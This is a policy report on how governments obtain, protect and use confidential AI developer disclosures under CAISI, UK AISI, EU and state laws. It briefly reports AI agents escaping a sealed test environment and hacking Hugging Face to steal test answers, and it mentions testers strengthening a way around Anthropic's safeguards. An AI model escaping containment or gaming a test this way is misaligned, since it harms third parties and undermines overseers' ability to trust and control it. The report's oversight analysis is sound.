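# Government Capacity to Use What AI Developers Disclose in Confidence

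## What AI developers tell governments in confidence, and what it takes to use it

A confidential disclosure is information or model access that an AI developer gives to a government body without making it public. Most such disclosures come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their models before release, use them in their own work and investigate when something goes wrong, so they know things that no ministry could easily find out alone. They publish some of this information and share some of it only with officials.

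In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe a major gap between what companies and governments understand about AI. They think it may widen as developers keep their strongest models in-house. Confidential disclosures can narrow the gap if someone in government can read, check and act on them.

### What developers disclose

The most direct disclosure is the model itself. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre. Developers often hand over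 versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers can't measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to help.

A developer can also share its staff's findings without giving the government access to the model. In March 2026 Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials about an unreleased model called Mythos that it believed made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the warnings on 29 March, and Anthropic publicly announced the model nine days later. A private warning gives officials time to prepare, though perhaps not much.

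Risk reports are longer and contain more argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to producing one every three to six months. Each report explains how the models might cause a catastrophe, what the tests found, what safeguards are in place and how well they work, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The public gets a redacted version. In the contents list of Anthropic's first report under the policy, one entry reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a comparable document, the Model Report, to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them.

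Some disclosures concern models that customers have never used. Arnold and Llerena note that the models a developer uses internally will mostly be more capable than its public ones, and may run with fewer safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers this internal use. A provision quoted on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) requires a large frontier developer to send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The word "any" matters because, as Arnold and Llerena note of such rules in general, a duty that depends on an assessment gives a company a reason to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum for the assessment.

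Developers also file incident reports, though it is not always clear when the law requires them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report OpenAI filed in 2026 that the EU's AI Act may not have required. The duty to report is no clearer in California. In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California Assembly, 2026), a briefing paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days. In August, a Cal OES official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual injury,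 death or very large damage, and the fourth requires, among other things, that the model deceived its developer. The state knew about the breach only through what the companies involved had chosen to disclose.

### Why the material stays private

Developers have decent reasons for secrecy. Their training methods are valuable to competitors. A full account of how a model broke into a system, or a list of where its safeguards fail, could serve as instructions for attackers. Anthropic's policy gives legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting a risk report, but does not limit redactions to these four. Outside readers cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether it hides dangerous instructions or something that would embarrass the developer.

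Confidentiality also helps the government, because a company will write down less of its bad news if it expects the press to report it. Arnold and Llerena want much more reporting than the law now requires, but they also ask for clear rules that protect companies' secrets.

The drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders cannot check what a developer reports. When the Hugging Face breach became public, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies began to scrutinise the account. They asked how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, and how long OpenAI took to notice. Arnold and Llerena judge that this outside work was invaluable, and most of the people doing it had no government job. If the official who receives a confidential report misreads a table or fails to see that a test is missing, there is usually nobody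 else to catch the mistake.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how US government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the data and share it with the public, whereas CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Any engineer can redo a crash-test analysis, so a bad one can be embarrassing, but a bad analysis of a secret model evaluation may never come to light.

Outsiders often cannot see whether the government acted on a disclosure. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law (statute text on CounselStack). Legislators and the governor may receive incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Cal OES's first annual report to the Legislature on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

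Some checks remain, such as whistleblowing by employees and outside reviews paid for by the developer. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and is redacted so heavily that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The company's oversight trust can also demand a review. The trust had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* examined a later risk report, which contained a redacted incident.

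### Who receives it

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its official name since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and sometimes publishes its findings, as it did in April 2026 on the hacking abilities of Mythos. The AI Office in Brussels supervises providers of general-purpose models across the EU. Under California's law, reports go to a cybersecurity centre inside Cal OES, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Other countries run smaller institutes, some of which work with the larger ones on common testing methods through an international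 network.

These bodies differ most in what they can do when a company refuses a request. CAISI and UK AISI are AI safety institutes, which test and study advanced AI but generally cannot compel a developer to hand anything over or punish it for refusing. The AI Office is a regulator that can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

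A company may let an institute's testers try things that its lawyers would never volunteer to a regulator, so institutes are not simply weaker regulators. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that turned a weak way around the company's safeguards into a strong one. Anthropic then used this to improve the safeguards. But an institute sees only what the developer agrees to show, and Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny. A regulator can also press reluctant companies for information, within the limits of its statute. Cal OES fits neither description well. The law obliges developers to report to it, but it is an emergency-management office, and when the largest incident of the summer fell outside the law's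 definition, it had to rely on the companies' cooperation.

### From receipt to use

After a developer decides to tell a government something, officials have six jobs to do before the information is of any use.

Governments have to obtain the material, by agreement or by law, early enough for it to matter. They have to protect it, since a leak could help an attacker or a competitor and would probably make the developer unwilling to share more. Somebody then has to sort and read what arrives, which is difficult when several companies send long technical documents in the same week. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) counts the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

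After reading a developer's claim, the government body must verify it with evidence that the developer does not control. Singer and colleagues treat this checking as government's part of the bargain in laws like SB 53, which rely on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence. The findings must then reach people with the authority to make decisions. The body must also keep the report and a record of what its staff concluded and did, in a form that next year's staff can find and compare with the next report.

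The arrangement works only if all six jobs go right. If each goes right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six go right together only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). If five never fail and the sixth succeeds one time in five, the whole arrangement works one time in five, however much money went into the other five. The real jobs are not independent, since a good reader who notices a missing annex, for example, can ask for it. Even so, a government with excellent testers can get very little from a disclosure if it does one of the other jobs badly.

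The case of Anthropic's Mythos model shows that an agency can be briefed on a model and still be unable to use it. By April 2026 Anthropic had briefed both the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend US banks, power plants and other essential services. CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the National Security Agency was using it. These two agencies have some of the government's best technical staff, but CISA had the most obvious defensive use for the model, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had no access. In June Defense One (2026) cited reports that CISA was about to get access, and that federal technology leaders were complaining in private that the White House's cyber office had not properly briefed them on how to use the model.

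At an August hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a California legislator asked whether the state's secure portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director for homeland security, gave no number and instead described working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents. He also said the office was still establishing its procedures for responding to a serious report.

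Even when a competent reader receives a report, the information may not be shared any further. Some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies submit about internal use. Arnold and Llerena object that such information may bear on national security and is far less useful if it stays in one state agency. Society then gets little benefit from the reporting despite the burden it imposes.

### A warning two weeks before release

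A hypothetical case illustrates the six jobs. Two weeks before the planned release of a new model, a frontier developer privately tells a government that the model has crossed the company's own threshold for cyberattack capability. In a few pages, the company reports the model's scores on its internal tests, states that the planned safeguards are sufficient, and offers government testers access to the model. It has published nothing and has not moved the release date.

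On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The government was still working out a review process, and companies did not yet know how to engage with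 it, how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

Unlike OpenAI, the hypothetical developer has neither slowed down nor told the public, which leaves the recipient with two weeks and no outside help. "Crossed the threshold" means little to an official who doesn't have the definition, and the definitions change. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company also chose and ran the tests that produced the scores. If the scores are right, operators of power grids and hospitals may need a warning before the release date, and somebody has to decide whether to warn them and whether to ask the company to wait.

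## Legal power to demand information and to act on it

The official who receives the two-week warning will probably want the company's full test results, access to the model and perhaps a later release date. Whether the company has to agree depends on which body the official works for. The table compares six bodies that might receive such a warning or seek one.

| Body | What developers must give it | Deadline | What it may do | Largest penalty |
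|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Nothing | None | Test models by agreement, advise | None |
| UK AISI | Nothing | None | Test models by agreement, advise, publish | None |
| EU AI Office | Documents and information needed to check compliance; access to the model, including source code | Set in each request | Evaluate the model; seek safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
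| Cal OES (California, SB 53) | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days for incidents; normally every three months for summaries | Review incident reports and pass them to other officials | $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
| Department of Financial Services (New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | The same, plus a statement of who owns and runs the company | 72 hours for incidents; normally every three months for summaries | Review and share reports; write further reporting rules | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, if the attorney general sues |
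| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Documents and testimony for a consumer protection investigation | Set in each demand | Investigate and bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices | Depends on the case |

### CAISI and UK AISI can only ask

CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into statute, though pending bills would. UK AISI also lacks legal powers, but Transformer finds that it has more influence inside its government, where it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

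President Trump's executive order of June 2026 left CAISI's legal position largely unchanged. The order called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains, the framework is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order provides a basis for workable regulation but regrets that companies can ignore it. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects instead that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and may have to defend the result in court.

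The US government has ways to stop a model. That June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. CAISI is part of the same department but does not have that power.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Office has the widest powers in the table. The EU AI Act assigns some of them to the office by name and others to the European Commission, of which the office is a part. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep and for anything else needed to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fine for a false or incomplete answer. A panel of independent scientists that advises the office can prompt a request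 for information it needs for its own work. Otherwise, the office must tie each question to a duty in the Act, so it cannot demand information merely because it would be useful.

When the documents are not enough, *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk itself, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work and request access through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, or by other means, including source code. The office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before any evaluation.

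*Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. Restriction or withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would allow the Commission to seek a model's withdrawal without having evaluated it, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a severe step. A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

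These are all formally requests, backed by the threat of a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. This is a mistake, because Article 101 has a single maximum for refusing documents, giving misleading answers, denying access to a model and ignoring a request for changes. The lower figures come from Article 99(5), which, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, concerns false information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that check some high-risk products. If hiding damaging documents cost a company at most 1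 per cent of turnover and the breach they proved cost up to 3 per cent, hiding them could be cheaper.

Fining a provider takes time because the Commission must first find that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act's duties also do not bind every model yet. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The note adds that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

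### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which may be the police rather than Cal OES. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing.

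New York's law takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's bank and insurance regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does but allows only 72 hours to report one. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement.

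Both laws require the recipient of incident reports to review them, but neither expressly empowers it to compel further answers, test the model or order a change. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" send an amended one but has no duty to. New York does require each large developer to name a contact who receives the office's inquiries.

New York's office can also write rules that require more reporting, including information about what followed an incident, and can pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 lets California officials pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but that provision does not mention the summaries. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already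 have.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. In California and New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published safety framework. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of annual revenue, at least fifteen times that share. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

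Neither state has shown that it has many people able to read a technical report on a frontier model. SB 53 appropriated no money. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs companies to a secure portal but does not describe who reads their submissions. A different body, the Department of Technology, is responsible for recommending better definitions of the models and developers the law covers, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

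New York's new DFS office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. That was just over three months before the law takes effect. The office will be able to charge its costs to the large developers, which SB 53 does not allow Cal OES to do. By mid-November the office had opened registration for developers, and the attorney general had announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

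### Whether federal law will override the states

Both state laws could lose much of their force if Congress overrode (pre-empted) them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every such move since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law.

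Congress could pre-empt state AI laws but has not. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have pre-empted them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer judged that the bill had almost no chance in that Congress because most Democrats found the pre-emption clause too broad. Democrats then won both chambers in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the change in control but that a federal standard may follow.

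The state laws also allow federal standards to replace their own incident-reporting rules. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, rule or guidance document as a substitute if its incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. SB 53 does not require developers who follow the federal standard to report to California as well, so the state could receive very few reports. New York's law has a similar clause but requires the developer to send the state a copy at the same time.

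SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with CAISI forbade a company to share certain results, the company might argue that it could not report them to the state.

### General powers turned on AI

A government without an AI statute can still use its older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can issue subpoenas, legal orders to produce documents or testimony. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that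 people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC can compel a developer to produce safety documents that CAISI, another federal body, can only request. But the FTC's power has a narrow purpose. A developer that has been honest with its customers and treated them fairly may have done nothing the FTC can pursue, however dangerous its model is. FTC investigations are also slow and mostly examine past conduct. One that opens in the summer and calls executives to testify in October would not help an official who has two weeks to act.

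The subpoenas may also affect what companies tell CAISI. A memo that a company writes for government testers is still a company document, and the FTC could later demand it, so a cautious lawyer might advise the safety team to put less in writing.

### The two-week warning under each law

The developer in the hypothetical case has no duty to tell anyone in Washington about its model. If it chooses to tell CAISI, the centre can test the model and write advice, but cannot delay the release. The White House could ask the company to wait. The Commerce Department could again try to use export controls, this time to stop the model, and would not need to consult anyone who had tested it. The FTC would need evidence of unfair or deceptive conduct and have to persuade a court to intervene. In Britain, too, the developer would be free to stay silent. UK AISI could test the model and alert the National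 Cyber Security Centre, which could help network operators prepare, but the institute has no power over the release date.

California's law would probably not produce a warning in time. A high score on a test is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. If the company has assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, it must send Cal OES a summary, but the next one may not be due for months. The company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases the model, so Cal OES would see these on the same day as the public.

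Whether SB 53 applies may also depend on what kind of hacking the model can do. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, it covers those that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that turned mediocre hackers into excellent ones might fall outside the definition if the hackers directed every step, however much damage they did.

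Nobody in California could use SB 53 to delay the release. If the company's published framework promised certain safeguards above the threshold and the company released the model without them, the attorney general could sue afterwards for up to $1 million. New York will have the same gaps from January, except that the DFS office could write a rule, without a new statute, requiring developers to report a crossed threshold. Developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the fine for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

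The AI Office is better placed than the others to get answers. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must give it a Model Report, and the office could open a dialogue at once or send a formal request with a short deadline. A full evaluation would be hard to complete in two weeks, because the office would have to consult the Board, obtain access and then run the tests. The Act's wording makes it easier to act after a model's release than before. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict "the making available on the market" of a model, or to withdraw or recall it. A provider would probably argue that these powers don't cover a model it has not yet put on sale.

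If the company ignored the request, the Commission could start proceedings that might lead to a fine. A fine would not recall copies of a model if the company had already published its weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.

### Whether the power to punish makes developers say less

In the hypothetical, the company gave its warning without being legally required to. Supporters of voluntary arrangements would cite this as evidence for their view, while supporters of legal duties would ask what the company left out.

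The argument for voluntary bodies is that developers will probably tell them more, and sooner, than they would tell a regulator that can fine them. A developer that tells such a regulator about a weak safeguard may be supplying evidence for a fine, so its lawyers will cut what they can and send the rest late. There is some evidence for this argument, since CAISI and UK AISI obtained unreleased models, and the chance to attack Anthropic's safeguards, without any legal powers.

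However, companies also volunteer information to bodies that can punish them. For example, Hennis describes an incident report that OpenAI filed in the EU, possibly without being required to. When a company is unsure whether the law requires a report, the risk of a fine is a reason to file one. But Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary sharing can bring extra scrutiny.

Advocates of voluntary disclosure also have to show that companies speak freely because they trust the recipient, which is hard to establish in the United States. In August 2026, OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force products from one of OpenAI's main competitors off the market. OpenAI may have wanted to help, or it may have wanted to avoid the same treatment, so its disclosure is weak evidence of what companies would share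 if they had nothing to fear.

Supporters of voluntary bodies often predict that legal duties would stop developers from sharing information informally. So far this does not seem to have happened. California's SB 53 had been in force for seven months, and the EU AI Office's powers for five days, when OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra. Its duties under those laws evidently did not stop it from talking to the US government. It is still unclear what would happen if CAISI itself gained the power to fine developers. The testers who now hear about problems early would then work for the body that issues the fines, and no country has tried this with an established institute.

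Comparing CAISI with UK AISI suggests that other factors matter at least as much as legal status. Neither can compel companies to cooperate, yet Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This count is a crude measure, because the companies wrote the documents and may not credit every finding. But UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and a company has more reason to share a model with people who are likely to find flaws in it.

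Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what to disclose, when and to whom. Supporters of compulsory disclosure argue that the developer's interests sometimes differ from the public's, and that the recipient cannot see what is missing. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that "not all developers" were reporting consistently and sufficiently. New York's legislature made the same finding in almost the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation, and neither finding includes an example. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence, because California's officials could not tell whether the companies had told them everything.

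But the break-in also complicates the case for compulsion, which relies on a legal duty to bring out what companies would otherwise withhold. California had such a duty in force at the time, but it did not cover the incident. The usefulness of a fixed reporting duty depends heavily on how well legislators predicted, a year or more in advance, what would go wrong. The company also still makes the first judgement about whether an incident falls under the duty.

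A power to demand information deals with omissions better than a list of reportable events does. Suppose the company in the hypothetical sends its capability scores but leaves out its tests of the safeguards. An AI Office official who notices the gap can demand the missing results under Article 91, and the company risks a fine if it refuses or misleads her. A CAISI official can request the results but can't compel the company to provide them. Both officials have to notice the gap first, so the legal power is most useful to an office whose staff already know what a complete set of tests looks like.

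Institutes without legal powers do receive valuable information early, and there is no evidence so far that they would stop receiving it if a separate regulator could demand the rest. A government that has only an institute depends on what developers choose to share. If it has only a reporting law, it can count on receiving only what the law defines as reportable. The AI Office is trying to combine informal talks with formal powers in a single body, so companies know that the official they talk to informally can later send them a formal request.

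## Receiving confidential material and keeping it secure

The developer in the two-week case has sent officials a few pages and offered them access to its model. If officials ask for the full test results, the developer's lawyers will want to know how to send them, who will read them and what will happen to them afterwards. An office that doesn't have answers ready could lose several of its fourteen days working them out.

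### From agreement to deletion

CAISI agrees with each developer on the terms under which the government receives confidential material. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Such memoranda usually record what the two sides intend and may not be enforceable in court. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property when developers give early access, but leaves the content of those rules to a framework that agencies design with the companies.

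In the EU, legislation sets the terms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires a decision demanding access to a model to specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The regulation, in force since August, also gives the Commission more power in the two-week case than the AI Act's articles do. If the matter is urgent and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

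According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must send Model Reports, incident reports and similar documents to the AI Office through the EU SEND platform. Documents for an evaluation or a fining case also need a qualified electronic signature, which ties the file to a verified identity. They count as received on the day the Commission acknowledges them. A file counts as not received if it will not open, contains malware or has a signature the Commission cannot verify, but the sender gets a chance to correct it.

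A developer should mark the passages it considers secret. In EU fining cases, the Commission can require a company to do this, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company fails to comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. When a developer stamps "confidential" on every page, the recipient's staff cannot tell which parts they could safely show to outsiders such as a power company.

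Staff then store the material where only named people can open it, and log who does. They also need to know who else may see it. According to NIST, experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. A developer that shares a model with CAISI may therefore be sharing it more widely than it realises.

The last step is to return or destroy the material. The AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This can conflict with the need to compare this year's report with next year's. An office can reasonably keep a Model Report for as long as it supervises the model, but it should record supervision as the purpose when the report arrives. It has much less reason to keep a copy of the model's weights after the tests are over.

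### What US law protects

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government. In most cases, courts used to allow this only if release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, as Varadarajan explains in *Narrowing FOIA’s Exemption for Business Secrets*. A company now has to show that it keeps the information private in practice. The Court left open whether the company must also show that the government promised to keep it private. If the government said nothing about confidentiality, Justice Department guidance treats the company's own practice as sufficient, according to LexBlog.

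Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects a developer's training methods well, but it may not protect information that would merely embarrass the developer. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the exemption covers only information that is commercial in itself. The case concerned the names of companies that supplied a drug for executions, and the court held that the prospect of bad publicity did not make those names commercial. Varadarajan also cites a New York ruling that a company's internal analysis of misconduct was not commercial information. By the same reasoning, an agency might have to release a report that a developer's staff had ignored warnings about a model, unless another exemption applied, such as the one for classified information.

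Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government creates, so CAISI's own test results would probably fall outside it, except where they repeat what the developer supplied. A developer's test results could be protected while less favorable government results could be withheld only under another exemption.

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a document but does not require it to. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* that FOIA gives companies no right to stop a release, as the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition* (2004) explains. But under the Trade Secrets Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job.

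Under the Trade Secrets Act, prosecutors must prove that the employee knew the information was confidential, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual. The Act therefore does little about carelessness. It covers some people on loan from private organisations but does not list contractors in general, so an agency must bind contractors to confidentiality through their contracts.

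A company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act either. It can ask a court to block a planned release as unlawful, which the court in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall* confirmed. That helps only if the company learns of the release in time, which it will not if an official leaks the file or a hacker steals it. The company also cannot count on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that lets companies sue over stolen secrets. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2018), a court ruled in a case against a Massachusetts state agency that this law does not apply to government entities.

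### What EU law protects

Article 78 is broader than the American rules. It obliges everyone involved in applying the AI Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and limits authorities to requesting strictly necessary data. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave office. The Commission's regulation extends Article 339 to the outside experts it appoints to evaluate models. Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess whether they have proper security procedures, and it can dismiss those who fail to maintain them.

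Article 78 preserves the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could alert hospitals to a dangerous model without publishing the developer's report. But the article requires only "adequate and effective" cybersecurity and sets no technical standard, even though a frontier model's weights need far stronger protection than a compliance form.

Fining cases can also expose confidential material, because a provider facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, which may include a competitor's documents. Under its regulation, the Commission gives unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them. A company that volunteers a document is deemed to have agreed to this access. If the Commission decides that something the company calls secret can be disclosed,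 the company has one week to object.

CCIA Europe's *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026), a submission from a technology trade group, called the safeguards in the draft regulation "disproportionately weak". The group's members have an interest in keeping their files private. Still, a developer might well hesitate to tell the AI Office about a shared weakness in the industry's safeguards if a rival's experts could later read its account.

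### What different disclosures need

Written risk reports need the least equipment. A document system with individual accounts, encryption and an access log is enough for most of them, though a report that describes a working attack needs more protection.

Testing over an API leaves the weights on the developer's computers, so the government cannot lose them. But the developer could learn from its logs which dangers the testers were looking for, and use that to prepare for the next round of tests. The Commission can therefore require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access when an evaluation needs this.

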